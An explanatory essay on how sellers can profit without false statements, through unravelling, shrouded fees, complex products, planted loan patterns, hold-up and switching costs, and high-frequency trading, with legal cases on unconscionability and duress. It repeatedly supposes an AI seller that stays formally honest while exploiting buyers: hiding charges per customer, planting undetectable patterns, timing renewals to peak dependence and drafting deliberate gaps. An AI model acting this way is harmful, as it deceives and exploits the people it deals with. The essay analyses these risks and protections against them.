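Suppose five sellers have bicycles worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 dollars, and buyers will pay the average value of the bicycles whose owners say nothing. If everyone keeps quiet, the price is 60 dollars. The owners of the two best bicycles can then do better by proving what theirs are worth. That lowers the average among the rest to 40, so the owner of the bicycle worth 60 proves its value too. The average then falls to 30, and the owner of the one worth 40 does the same. Only the worst bicycle remains, and buyers can infer its value from its owner's silence. Economists call this process unravelling. Where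 it works, buyers learn everything even if sellers have no legal duty to disclose.

Owners will all prove what their bicycles are worth only if proof is cheap. If proof costs 25 dollars, the owners of the two best bicycles still pay for it, but the other three stay silent and sell at 40 dollars, so whoever buys the worst bicycle overpays by 20 dollars. An AI that can document quality at almost no cost would help buyers.

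Buyers must also realise how much the seller knows. Suppose 60 percent of products are good, so buyers will pay 50 for one they know nothing about. If they think there is at most a one-in-three chance that the seller has checked a product, they will still buy it when the seller says nothing. A seller that has checked them all can then sell every bad one at full price. People who underestimate what an AI can infer from a few photographs or messages would make the same error.

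A buyer also cannot be suspicious about a subject she has never thought of. If she does not know that manufacturers recall faulty batteries, she will not notice that the seller did not mention recalls, particularly after the seller has helpfully described forty other features.

A seller can also avoid unravelling by limiting what it learns. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the coarse test works just as well when the seller sees the result privately and may withhold it, provided the seller cannot misreport it and buyers know which test it ran. Sceptical buyers can pressure the seller into revealing the result, but the seller has no further facts to reveal. A superhuman AI would have trouble using this approach, because buyers would suspect that it had learned far more than the test showed. Its operator might have to leave the inspection to a separate, much simpler system.

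A buyer dealing with an AI that never makes a false statement could ask whether it knows anything that would make her refuse the deal at this price. A human seller can say he didn't realise a fact mattered to her, but an AI that predicts her choices well doesn't have that excuse. If the AI declines to answer, she should usually assume the answer is yes. Girault asked Organ a narrower version of this question, got no reply, and sold anyway.

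The AI's best defence would be to refuse the question in every sale, whatever it knew. Whether this earns more than answering depends on the share of its products that are good. If 60 percent are good and the price is 50, it sells every product by refusing and only the good ones by answering. If 30 percent are good, it sells nothing by refusing, so it does better to answer.

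## How can contract terms transfer value without a false statement?

A buyer who knows exactly what a bicycle is worth can still lose money through the sales contract. An expensive term takes money from her just as a higher price does, but she may miss it because few people read everything they sign. The seller can print the term in full and draw her attention to something else.

Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, give an example from the American bank Chase, which charged no interest on debts that customers transferred from other credit cards. The fine print let Chase put customers' repayments towards the debt with the lowest interest rate first. Suppose a customer transferred 2,000 dollars, spent another 1,000 at 20 percent interest, and then repaid 1,000. She would still owe all of the expensive debt,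 and would pay about 200 dollars a year in interest on it. (A 2009 federal law largely ended this practice by requiring card issuers to put anything above the minimum payment towards the most expensive debt first.)

### A room for 85 dollars

Gabaix and Laibson call a feature shrouded if a seller hides it even though revealing it would cost almost nothing. They cite a finding that only 3 percent of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought their printer, although the ink used over a printer's life costs ten times as much as the printer.

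Their main example is a hotel. Suppose competing hotels each spend 100 dollars to supply a room and charge 30 for extras, such as parking, that cost them nothing. Half of the guests don't think about the extras when they book and end up paying the 30. The others expect the charge and avoid it, for example by taking a taxi, at a cost of 10 in money and trouble. The hotels collect an average of 15 per guest in fees, so competition pushes the price of a room down to 85.

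| Guest | Room | Fee or effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 85 | 30 | 115 |
| Attentive | 85 | 10 | 95 |
| Anyone at an honest hotel | 100 | 0 | 100 |

An honest hotel that charges 100 with free parking cannot win the inattentive guests by advertising its rivals' parking fee, even if advertising is free. A guest who takes in the advertisement also learns how to avoid the fee. She can book a rival's room for 85, take a taxi, and be 5 dollars better off than at the honest hotel. Guests who ignore the advertisement see only that 85 is less than 100, so they choose the rival too. The rivals, meanwhile, have no reason to educate guests who pay them 30 for parking. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing.

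The hotels make no profit, but each inattentive guest pays 15 more than her room costs the hotel. That money funds a discount of 15 for an attentive guest, who uses up 10 of it avoiding the fee. So each inattentive guest loses 15, each attentive guest gains 5, and the remaining 10 is wasted.

Hotels keep the fee hidden as long as more than a third of guests are inattentive. A hotel could instead charge 10 openly for parking, and everyone would pay, since avoiding the fee costs just as much. This would earn 10 per guest, more than a hidden fee of 30 earns if fewer than a third of guests pay it. The room would then cost 90, and everyone would pay 100 in total.

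Customers also learn. If guests face the fee ten times, and inattentive ones pay it five times before they start avoiding it, the share of guests who must be inattentive to guarantee that the fee stays hidden rises from a third to two thirds. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay less in such fees the longer they stay with a bank, but they expect firms to keep inventing new fees as people learn to avoid the old ones. A human marketing department needs time to do that, whereas an AI could write a different set of charges for every customer.

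### When the sellers keep the money

In the hotel example, competition returns all the fee income to guests as a group. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) shows that sellers can keep some of it if the visible price cannot fall far enough. For instance, a bank may be unable to lower the visible price of an account below zero, because if it paid people to open accounts, some would take the money and never use them.

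Suppose 1,200 people each want a bank account, which costs a bank 50 dollars a year to run. The visible price is zero, but every customer pays 80 in charges that she ignored when choosing a bank and cannot avoid. The account is worth only 58 to her, so she would be better off without it. With three equal banks, each earns 30 dollars from each of its 400 customers, or 12,000 in total. A bank that revealed everyone's charges could win the whole market, but informed customers would pay at most 58. It would earn at most 8 dollars from each of 1,200 customers, or 9,600 in total, so it keeps quiet. With a fourth bank, each earns only 9,000 by keeping quiet, so revealing the charges becomes more profitable. Competition then brings the total price down to 50.

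This protection fails for the worst products. If the account is worth only 45 to a customer, informed people won't pay enough to cover its cost. No bank can profit by informing them, so the charges stay hidden however many banks there are. Charges can also stay hidden when the market offers a better product. Heidhues and colleagues argue that a company that explained the fees on its actively managed funds would mostly send customers to cheap index funds, on which competition leaves almost no profit.

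Heidhues and colleagues assume that any firm can inform every customer at no cost. This makes their result stronger, since real firms would have even less reason to inform customers. They suggest a practical test of whether a seller could still profitably sell the product to someone who understood the full price. An AI seller that obeys only the rules of formally fair exchange may profit more from a product that fails this test than from one that passes.

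### Formulas instead of fees

A buyer who finds a list of fees can add them up, but a formula is harder to work out. In 2007 the French bank Crédit Agricole sold more than 2 billion euros' worth of an eight-year investment called Jayanne 4. It credited 5 percent for each of the first three years, and 5 percent for each later year in which none of four share indices stood below its starting level. At the end, investors got their money back plus whichever was larger: the total credited or the average rise of the four indices, measured every six months and capped at 100 percent. They earned a little under 2 percent a year.

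*Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée, 2016) studied 53,541 such products, which banks sold to households in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010. An algorithm counted the features in a description of each formula. The average was 2.5 and the maximum was 7.

To find out what the banks earned, Célérier and Vallée calculated the fair value of 141 products linked to the same share index. The banks' undisclosed markup averaged 0.76 percent a year. With disclosed fees, the total came to 1.4 percent a year, or 7 percent over five years. Comparing otherwise similar products, they found that one more feature went with

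- 0.34 percentage points more markup a year;
- 0.29 points more on the advertised best-case return;
- 0.40 points less actual return a year, among products that had matured.

Savings banks, whose customers tend to have lower incomes, sold more complex products than commercial banks did.

These are correlations, and the markups come from only two months of sales. Banks may not have added features to confuse anyone. The published version of the study, *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (Celerier and Vallee 2017), describes complexity as a by-product of satisfying customers who want high returns. A bank that wants to advertise 8 percent when interest rates are at 3 percent has to add conditions under which it pays less. More complex products can also be better. In the theoretical model in *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco 2023), complexity and quality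 both rise when the designer's interests are closer to the customer's.

Since 2007, European law has required sellers of these products to disclose their fees. Célérier and Vallée think this may have encouraged banks to move their profit into the formula. In 2010, France instead limited formulas to three features if the investor could lose capital. Such a limit reduces what a buyer has to check, whether a person or an AI wrote the contract.

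### A pattern that buyers cannot find

An investor in Jayanne 4 could have hired an expert to value it. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) argues that a seller can design products that no expert could value, even if every document is public.

The idea resembles one used in cryptography. It is easy to multiply 7,019 by 5,683 and get 39,888,977, but much harder to find the two factors from the product. If the product has a thousand digits, the person who chose the factors knows them, but nobody else has a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer. A seller could easily write a contract that paid out according to a factor of such a number, and a buyer would have no practical way to value it. Nobody would buy such a strange contract, but Arora and colleagues show that a similar trick could work with ordinary-looking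 bundles of loans.

A bank holds loans in many classes, such as mortgages in one region to people with similar credit scores. Each loan in a good class has a 50% chance of defaulting, while every loan in a bad class defaults. The bank knows which classes are bad, but buyers know only roughly how many are. The bank bundles the loans into products and publishes a list of the loans in each one.

Suppose each product holds 400 loans from 400 different classes and pays a fixed sum unless more than 240 of them default. If all the loans are good, about 200 will default, and the product has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of failing. If 2 percent of loans are bad and the bank spreads them at random, a typical product contains 8 bad loans and still has only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of failing. This is how bundling is supposed to protect buyers, who hardly need to know which loans are bad. But if the bank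 puts 80 bad loans into one product, that product fails almost half the time.

The bank therefore concentrates its bad loans in a minority of the products. Buyers can see which loan classes each product contains, but they don't know which classes are bad, so they have to look for a suspicious pattern. In a diagram with one row of dots for the products and another for the classes, a line connects a product to a class if the product contains a loan from it. The pattern is a group of products and a group of classes with more lines between them than chance would produce.

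A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible group, but there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 classes out of 100, and a real bank might have thousands of classes. If the bank makes the group large and the pattern faint enough, no known method finds the group in a practical amount of time.

Arora and colleagues estimate how much the bad loans can cost buyers. With 400 loans in each product and four times as many classes as products, their formulas give roughly the following, ignoring constant factors:

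| How the bank sells the loans | Buyers' loss from bad loans |
|---|---|
| Directly | 1 |
| In randomly filled products | 0.2 |
| In products with a hidden pattern | 2 |

Bundling can thus double the damage instead of protecting against it. In some versions of the model, buyers cannot prove, even after the losses, that the seller arranged the loans deliberately.

### How far to trust the result

The result depends on an unproved assumption that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random diagram of this kind from one with a planted dense group. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP because it requires typical cases to be hard, not only the worst ones. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) describes a common way to support such assumptions, which is to show that a fast solution would also solve another problem believed to be hard. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II*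 (2026) offers other evidence for a related problem, but it relies on a heuristic about which algorithms are worth considering. The loss estimates are only approximate for markets of realistic size. There is no evidence that any bank has used the trick, though Arora and colleagues point out that such evidence would be hard to find.

A buyer who knows about the trick can protect herself by assuming the worst and paying less. Honest sellers then bear the cost. Arora and colleagues calculate how much a seller loses because buyers don't trust it, in an example where a tenth of the loan classes are bad and the seller values cash somewhat more than loans. As a share of what the loans would be worth if none were bad, the loss is about 6.2 percent if the seller sells them directly, 2.3 percent if it bundles them and buyers can check for patterns, and 8.5 percent if it bundles them and buyers can't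 check. If it sold nothing, it would lose 9 percent.

An AI that never makes a false statement could avoid most of this loss by saying that it filled the products at random, if it did. If it had planted a pattern, it would have to avoid the question, so the trick works mainly against buyers who don't know to ask. Buyers could also insist that someone else assign the loans to products. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2010) shows that the problem disappears if sellers have to build the products in a prescribed form.

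### What courts look at

American courts can refuse to enforce a contract they find unconscionable. The best-known case is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.*, which a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 1965. Ora Lee Williams bought about 1,800 dollars' worth of household goods on credit over five years and paid back about 1,400. Her contracts spread each payment across everything she still owed on, so she could not finish paying for any item until she had paid for them all. When she fell behind after buying a 515-dollar stereo, the store tried to take back everything she had bought since 1957.

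The appeals court described a contract as unconscionable when one party lacked a meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favoured the other. To judge whether Williams had a meaningful choice, a court could ask whether she had a reasonable chance to understand the terms, or whether the store had buried them in fine print. The appeals court sent the case back for the trial court to consider whether the contract was unconscionable.

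Courts use this power sparingly, and rarely because of a high price alone. They are also less willing to protect companies than consumers, so the professional investors who buy bundles of loans could expect little help.

The Supreme Court of Canada went further in *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020). Uber's contract required a driver to arbitrate any dispute in the Netherlands, which would have cost him about 14,500 US dollars to begin. The court refused to enforce the clause because the parties had unequal bargaining power and the bargain was bad for him. It did not require proof that Uber had knowingly taken advantage of him. The court gave a contract that only one side can fully understand as one example of unequal power. Most contracts that a superhuman AI drafted for an unaided person to sign could fit that description.

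Under the European Union's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to her detriment. The EU's Court of Justice has said that national courts should ask whether a seller who dealt fairly could reasonably expect the consumer to have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. This test works well for hidden charges, since hardly anyone would agree to them if the seller pointed them out.

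Under the directive, courts may not review whether a price is fair if the contract states its main subject and price in plain language, so the directive would not help someone who paid 98 dollars for a bicycle that the seller would have sold for 60. It also does not cover terms that the parties negotiated individually. A personalised contract that the customer can only accept or refuse should still count as a standard one, because she could not influence it. The exception for negotiated terms did little harm when negotiating each clause meant paying a lawyer by the hour, but an AI could bargain over every clause, giving way on some to win others, and that might take the whole contract outside the directive.

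### Can the buyer's own AI read the contract?

Buyers can now ask an AI to read a contract before they sign it, which should help a lot with hidden fees. In the example of the bank account that costs 50 dollars to run and is worth 45, software that showed every customer the full price would end the trade. Software can also help with formulas, since Célérier and Vallée used a commercial pricing package to value the 141 products they studied.

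But people who don't use such software could end up paying more. Suppose an AI cuts the cost of avoiding the hotel's parking fee from 10 dollars to 1, and 90 percent of guests use it. A hotel that charged openly for parking could now get only 1 dollar per guest, while a hidden fee of 30 dollars, paid only by the other 10 percent, still brings in an average of 3. The hotels therefore keep the hidden fee and charge 97 dollars for a room. The total cost is 98 dollars for guests with an AI and 127 for the rest, who paid 115 before. The hidden fee disappears only if fewer than one guest in thirty overlooks it.

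A buyer can also understand a term correctly without knowing what it will cost. Suppose a maintenance contract ties its yearly fee to the price of a battery metal. The buyer's AI can explain the clause perfectly, but if the seller's AI is much better at forecasting metal prices, only the seller will know that the fee is likely to double. The buyer would do better to ask for a fixed fee, or at least a cap.

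To plant a pattern of the kind Arora and colleagues describe, the seller needs only its private knowledge of which loans are bad and a source of random numbers, not unusual intelligence. If the conjecture that such patterns are infeasible to find is right, the buyer could not find one even with a superhuman AI as capable as the seller's. Her AI could still recognise that the contract leaves room for such a pattern, and advise her not to sign unless someone other than the seller chooses which loans go into the products.

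## What can be charged once the other side depends on the supplier?

If a company runs its accounts on one supplier's software, and moving its records and retraining its staff would cost 30,000 dollars, the supplier can charge it nearly 30,000 dollars more than a rival would. Economists call it hold-up when one side demands better terms after the other has made an investment it cannot use elsewhere. The supplier can do this without lying or breaking a promise, as long as the contract has expired or leaves some terms open.

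### A press that is expensive to move

The classic example is in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978). A man installs a printing press for a newspaper publisher, who agrees to pay him 5,500 dollars a day. The press costs 4,000 a day to pay off and 1,500 to run, so he just breaks even. Once it is installed, he owes the 4,000 whatever happens. A second publisher nearby would pay at most 3,500 a day, and moving the press elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of 1,000 a day after running costs.

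| Press owner's position | Lowest daily price he would accept | Most the publisher can take from him |
|---|---|---|
| Before installing the press | 5,500 | 0 |
| Installed, with a second publisher nearby | 3,500 | 2,000 |
| Installed, with no other publisher nearby | 2,500 | 3,000 |

The publisher is vulnerable too. A newspaper that misses a night's printing loses that day's sales, so the press owner could threaten to stop printing and demand more than 5,500. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not. A book publisher can tolerate a delay and can use a press anywhere in the country.

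Neither side needs to be a monopolist at the start. Many firms can bid for a contract, but the winner afterwards has an advantage over all the others. The economist Oliver Williamson, quoted in Farrell and Klemperer's *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006), called this the "fundamental transformation".

### Gaps in the contract

The publisher in this example gets his lower price by going back on the contract, perhaps with a false story about bad business. An AI that follows the rules of formally fair exchange can't break the contract or lie, so it has to wait until the contract expires or use what the contract leaves out. Every long contract leaves something out, because nobody can foresee every event and negotiating over all of them would cost too much. Whoever owns an asset usually decides whatever the contract does not settle. If a five-year software contract fixes the annual fee but does not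 mention exporting data, the supplier can set its own price for an export in year four, when the customer wants to leave.

A contract term that protects one side can expose the other. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, so that Fisher could safely invest in the machines to make them. This left General Motors at risk of high prices, so the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6 percent. The 17.6 percent had to pay for the capital invested, and as Fisher made more bodies with the same capital, General Motors came to think it far too much. Fisher also refused to build its plants next to General Motors' own. General Motors bought the rest of the company in 1926. This account comes from Klein and colleagues, and later economists, including Coase, have disputed that Fisher exploited the contract. Either way, the formula was weak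 because a supplier that earns a percentage on its costs gains little by cutting them.

### Investments that nobody makes

Hold-up moves money from one party to the other, but the fear of it destroys value. Suppose the press's work is worth 7,000 dollars a day to the publisher. The press costs 5,500 a day in all, so the trade would create a surplus of 1,500. If the owner expects the publisher to cut the price to 3,500, he expects to lose 2,000 a day, so he never installs the press and the whole surplus is lost. Klein and colleagues add that firms also spend money on standby equipment and larger stocks to protect themselves.

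The stronger party therefore has a reason to commit to terms in advance. An AI that always keeps its contracts is well placed to do this, because the other side can invest trusting its promise. But the promise only has to cover the cost of the investment. A publisher who could credibly promise 5,501 dollars a day would get his press and still keep nearly all of the 1,500.

### Twenty, then eighty

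For most customers the investment is the trouble of moving to another supplier, which economists call a switching cost. Farrell and Klemperer cite one study that put the cost of changing banks for a Norwegian loan at about 4 percent of the loan, and another that put the cost of changing breakfast cereals at $3.43. The second figure is more than any of the cereals cost, so such estimates must include a good deal of habit.

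Their simplest model has two periods. Suppose any supplier spends $50 per period to serve a customer, and switching suppliers after the first period would cost the customer $30. In the second period a rival offers a price of $50, but switching would bring her total to $80, so her current supplier can charge just under $80. Suppliers expect this later profit of $30, so competition for the customer drives the first-period price down to $20. In general, the first-period price is the cost of service minus the switching cost, and the second-period price is the cost of service plus the switching cost.

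| Situation | First price | Second price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Switching cost of 30, several suppliers at the start | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Switching cost of 30, one supplier at the start, charging 50 | 50 | 80 | 130 |

One might expect customers who do not foresee the second price to lose the most. In this model it makes no difference. A short-sighted customer also takes the cheapest first offer, which is 20, so she pays 100 in total like everyone else. The customer who loses 30 is the one who had no choice of supplier at the start and so got no discount. (A lone supplier could well charge more than 50 in the first period too.)

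The discount often falls short in practice. With a switching cost of 70, the first price would have to be minus 20, meaning the supplier would have to pay customers 20 to sign up, which is impractical. Suppliers may also spend their expected profit on advertising instead of discounts. A supplier that has to charge old and new customers the same price is tempted to keep it high, because old customers cannot easily leave. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs probably raise prices overall.

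Even a full discount does not protect a customer who gives up a cheaper alternative. Suppose a firm keeps its accounts by hand for 45 dollars a period, and would have to spend another 30 to hire and train a bookkeeper again if it stopped. Software suppliers can charge 75 in the second period, because going back would cost the firm that much, and competition for the firm's business brings the first-period price down to 25. A manager who compares only the first-period costs, 25 and 45, dismisses the bookkeeper. The firm then pays 100 over the two periods for work it used to do for 90, and the suppliers make no profit.

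### VMware and its new owner

VMware's software lets one physical server do the work of many, and large companies have built their data centres around it. The chip and software company Broadcom bought VMware in November 2023. The next month it stopped selling permanent licences and stopped renewing support for existing ones. It offered subscriptions to a few bundles of products instead.

The American telephone company AT&T, which ran about 75,000 virtual machines on VMware's software, sued Broadcom in 2024. An AT&T executive had written to Broadcom that the proposed terms would raise the company's annual cost by 1,050 percent, to 11.5 times what it had been. Broadcom said that it had halved the list price of its main bundle, that subscriptions were standard in the industry, and that VMware had begun moving to them before the purchase. It also denied that AT&T's contract entitled AT&T to further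 support.

The companies settled in November 2024, so no court decided whether Broadcom had kept its contract. The percentage comes from one side in the dispute, and the bundle included products AT&T said it did not want. Still, the case shows a weakness in the two-period model, because customers who bought permanent licences years earlier are unlikely to have received a discount for a change a later owner would make.

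Companies that build on AI models can lose their supplier even faster. In June 2025 the coding-tool company Windsurf said Anthropic had cut off nearly all of its direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic executive said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf stayed in business partly because it could offer other companies' models. Anthropic withdrew access rather than raising its price, but a supplier willing to do that at such short notice could also have demanded a higher price to continue.

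### The wreck of the *Richmond*

An accident can make someone dependent on a supplier within an hour. In August 1849 the whaling ship *Richmond*, nearly full of oil after three years at sea, ran onto rocks near the Bering Strait. Winter would close the sea within about three weeks, and the nearest safe port was in Hawaii, 5,000 miles away. Three other whalers reached the wreck, each with room for more oil. One of their captains agreed to take some if the *Richmond*'s captain put it up for auction. The rescuers bid a dollar a barrel or less, and someone bought the ship for five dollars.

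The *Richmond*'s owners sued, and in *Post v. Jones* (December Term 1856) the U.S. Supreme Court treated the sale as void. Justice Robert Grier called the auction a contrivance, held where there was "no market, no money, no competition". The rescuers had argued that selling was better for everyone than losing the whole cargo. That was true for the captain, who would have lost everything to the ice, but Grier rejected the argument because it would justify every sale to a rescuer. The court gave the rescuers half of what they had saved, plus freight for carrying the owners' half to its home port.

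English judges treat rescues at sea in much the same way. In the Court of Appeal case *Lloyds Bank Ltd v Bundy* (1974), Lord Denning recalled *The Port Caledonia and The Anna*, a 1903 case in which a rescuer refused to provide a rope unless he was paid £1,000. Courts enforce such agreements unless they are manifestly unfair, in which case they set a fair sum themselves. Lennox-King explains in *Laying the Mark to Port and Starboard* that a ship's desperation is not enough to set an agreement aside, because nearly every ship that needs rescuing is desperate, and that the price must also be exorbitant.

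### Where pressure becomes duress

On land, judges look mainly at how someone came to agree, and much less at the price. In Lord Denning's example, the common law does not help a homeless man who agrees to a high rent just to get a roof over his head. Denning wanted a general rule against grossly unfair bargains between very unequal parties, but the other two judges decided the case on narrower grounds, and English law has not adopted his rule.

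The UK Supreme Court considered lawful pressure by a sole supplier in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). Times Travel, a travel agent, sold almost nothing except flights to and from Pakistan, and Pakistan International was the only airline that flew the route. Some agents were claiming commission that they said the airline had not paid. The airline cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice that it would end their arrangement. It was entitled to do both. Times Travel would otherwise have gone out of business, so it signed a new agreement and gave up its claim to past commission.

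The court let the new agreement stand. According to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021), someone who wants to escape a contract because of economic duress has to show that

- the pressure was illegitimate,
- it caused them to agree, and
- they had no reasonable alternative.

Times Travel failed on the first point. English courts have found lawful acts illegitimate in only two kinds of case. In one, the stronger party threatens to use what it knows about a crime. In the other, it has exposed itself to a legal claim and uses reprehensible means to make the claimant vulnerable enough to drop it. Lord Hodge saw no reprehensible means here. Scottish Legal News' *Travel agent loses Supreme Court appeal alleging lawful economic duress* quotes him as seeing only "hard-nosed commercial negotiation" that exploited a monopoly.

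English law would therefore usually allow an AI supplier to let a contract expire when the customer most needs it and then demand a high price, although a court could cut the price of a rescue at sea.

### What greater capability adds

Suppliers rarely know how much it would cost a customer to leave. A supplier that knew could charge each customer the most she would pay to stay. An AI that handles a customer's daily work would be well placed to estimate that cost.

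Better estimates of switching costs also let a supplier profit from a customer who ignores future prices. Farrell and Klemperer's customer could safely ignore them because every supplier would later charge her the same. Suppose her switching costs are 30 dollars but ordinary suppliers can detect only 20, so they offer 30 now and will charge 70 later. An AI that detects the full 30 wins her with an offer just below 30 and then charges 80. She pays almost 110 in total instead of 100, and the AI keeps nearly 10 as profit.

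Switching costs also change over time. A shop might be able to replace its payment system for 5,000 dollars in February but lose 200,000 dollars by trying it in the week before Christmas, so the supplier gains if the contract expires in mid-December. Any good salesperson would think of Christmas, but an AI that sees each customer's orders, payroll and correspondence could find the equivalent week for that customer and propose that renewal date years ahead.

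The same foresight helps the AI draft the contract. Suppose it expects regulators to demand a new reporting format in two years. It can offer a contract that fixes every current price and does not mention new formats. The customer's own AI would notice the gap only if it also expected the change or if it objected to every open point. Objecting to every open point would slow the negotiation.

A supplier can also build dependence into the product. Klein and colleagues describe an ice-cream company whose franchisees had to buy all their equipment except one patented part, which the company rented to them for a dollar a month. The other equipment was worth much less without that part, so a franchisee had a lot to lose if the company ended the arrangement. Klein and colleagues think the company did this to stop franchisees from letting quality slip, but a supplier could use the same design to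 raise the rent.

### Keeping the option to leave

The simplest protection is a long contract with a fixed price. Such contracts can be hard to enforce. In 1978, nearly three years after Westinghouse cancelled its contracts to supply uranium, the lawsuits were still undecided, and customers who had settled had accepted much less than the contracts promised them. An AI that always keeps its contracts removes this problem, so long contracts should work better against it than against many human firms. But Farrell and Klemperer point out that a supplier can exploit customers through low quality as well as high prices. An AI service could keep to the agreed price but become slower or fall behind newer models. A fixed price is also bad for the customer if costs fall. A customer who has promised to pay 50 a year for ten years loses far more than 30 if rivals soon charge 5.

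Customers may instead rely on the supplier's wish to keep their business. This protects a customer only if the supplier expects more future profit from her than it could take now. If she brings in a profit of 5 a year and the supplier discounts future profits at 10 percent a year, her business is worth 50, which is enough to stop the supplier from taking 30 now but not 100. Customers pay for this protection through the yearly profit. It is weakest against a supplier that can tell when they are most dependent, and it fails when the relationship is about to end anyway.

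Keeping a second supplier ready makes it cheaper to leave the first, but it isn't always worth the money. Suppose a customer can spend 10 dollars on a second supplier, which lowers her switching cost from 30 to 5. If she had only one supplier to choose from at the start and it charged 50, her total, including the 10, falls from 130 to 115. If several suppliers competed for her at the start, they would charge her 45 and then 55. That adds up to the same 100 she would have paid without the second supplier, so the 10 is wasted. A company can also run an openly available AI model on its own computers. Nobody can then cut off its access, but it has to pay for the computers and may have to accept a weaker model.

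Rules on portability lower switching costs for everyone. Farrell and Klemperer favour policies that promote compatibility, because firms probably make their products incompatible too often. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers move their data elsewhere, and from January 2027 it generally bans charges for switching. Customers who switch must still retrain their staff and rebuild the procedures they designed around the old supplier's system.

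Most rescuers of ships in distress work under Lloyd's Open Form, a standard contract that lets them start at once without negotiating a price. Arbitrators in London set the reward afterwards, so the rescuer gains nothing by waiting until the ship is sinking. Arbitrators could also settle the terms left open in an AI supplier's contract, but they would need to check what the service costs and what it is worth, and the supplier might be the only party that knows.

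## What does high-frequency trading show about speed and information?

Someone selling shares can choose among many buyers, unlike a company tied to one software supplier. Many of those buyers are now programs, including those of high-frequency trading firms, which send and cancel orders within millionths of a second. The firms trade on the same exchanges as pension funds and private investors, under the same rules. These markets show how much a huge speed advantage earns when everyone can see the prices and nobody has to trade with anyone in particular.

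### How a fast trader picks off a stale price

Much of the trading on an exchange goes through market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The gap between them, called the spread, pays the market maker for always being available. Suppose a share is worth 100 dollars, and a market maker offers to buy at 99.995 and sell at 100.005. A related price then jumps in Chicago, and every fast firm can see that the share is now worth 100.05.

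1. The market maker sends a message cancelling its offer to sell at 100.005, which is now stale.
2. At the same moment, four other fast firms send orders to buy at 100.005.
3. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so one of the five comes first even if all of them reacted equally quickly.
4. Four times out of five, the first message comes from one of the other firms. That firm buys a share worth 100.05 for 100.005 and gains 4.5 cents at the market maker's expense.

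Traders call this sniping, or latency arbitrage. The trade is formally fair, since the market maker had offered that price and nobody lied. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, call the resulting race for speed a symptom of flawed market design.

Ordinary investors bear the cost of sniping. Suppose nine of them trade for every jump in the price. Each pays half the spread, or 0.5 cents, for a total of 4.5 cents. A slow market maker that loses every race loses 4.5 cents at each jump, so it just breaks even and cannot afford a narrower spread. A fast market maker loses only four races in five and keeps 0.9 cents on average. But it could also earn 0.9 cents by sniping other firms' offers, so it has no reason to accept less. Without sniping, the spread would fall to zero if market makers had no other costs.

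Adding more fast firms would not help investors in this example. The firms would divide the same 4.5 cents among themselves, and each would spend money on microwave links and special hardware to win a larger share.

### A race every minute

Ordinary market data do not show these races, because they leave out the orders that arrived too late. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021) used a fuller record that the British financial regulator obtained from the London Stock Exchange. It contains about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including notices of failed attempts. They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

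The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume in these shares. Six firms won 82 percent of the races, and much of what they took came from slower firms' offers.

The average race was worth about 2 pounds, and in a fifth of races, whoever got the trade would have lost money, judged by the price one second later. Spread over all other trading, the cost was about 0.005 percent of the amount traded, or 50 pence on a trade of 10,000 pounds. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17 percent. They put the yearly total at about 60 million pounds in Britain and 5 billion dollars in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure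 ranges from 2.3 to 8.4 billion depending on how they define a race, and it is rough because it is extrapolated from nine weeks in one country. They conclude that ordinary households need not worry about this cost when they save for retirement, though it matters to large investors.

Meanwhile, automation has made trading cheaper. In early 2003 the New York Stock Exchange replaced price quotes that its specialists updated by hand with automatic ones, a few shares at a time, which gave trading algorithms faster information. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) used the staggered introduction to separate the effect of algorithms from other changes, and found that algorithms narrowed spreads on large companies' shares. An investor can therefore lose a little to the fastest machines and still pay less than she did when people did the work.

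### Slowing the exchange down

Budish and colleagues propose collecting orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then executing them together at a single price. A market maker would normally have time to cancel a stale offer before the auction. If it failed to, the firms wanting the share would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards 100.05 and leave little to gain from being first.

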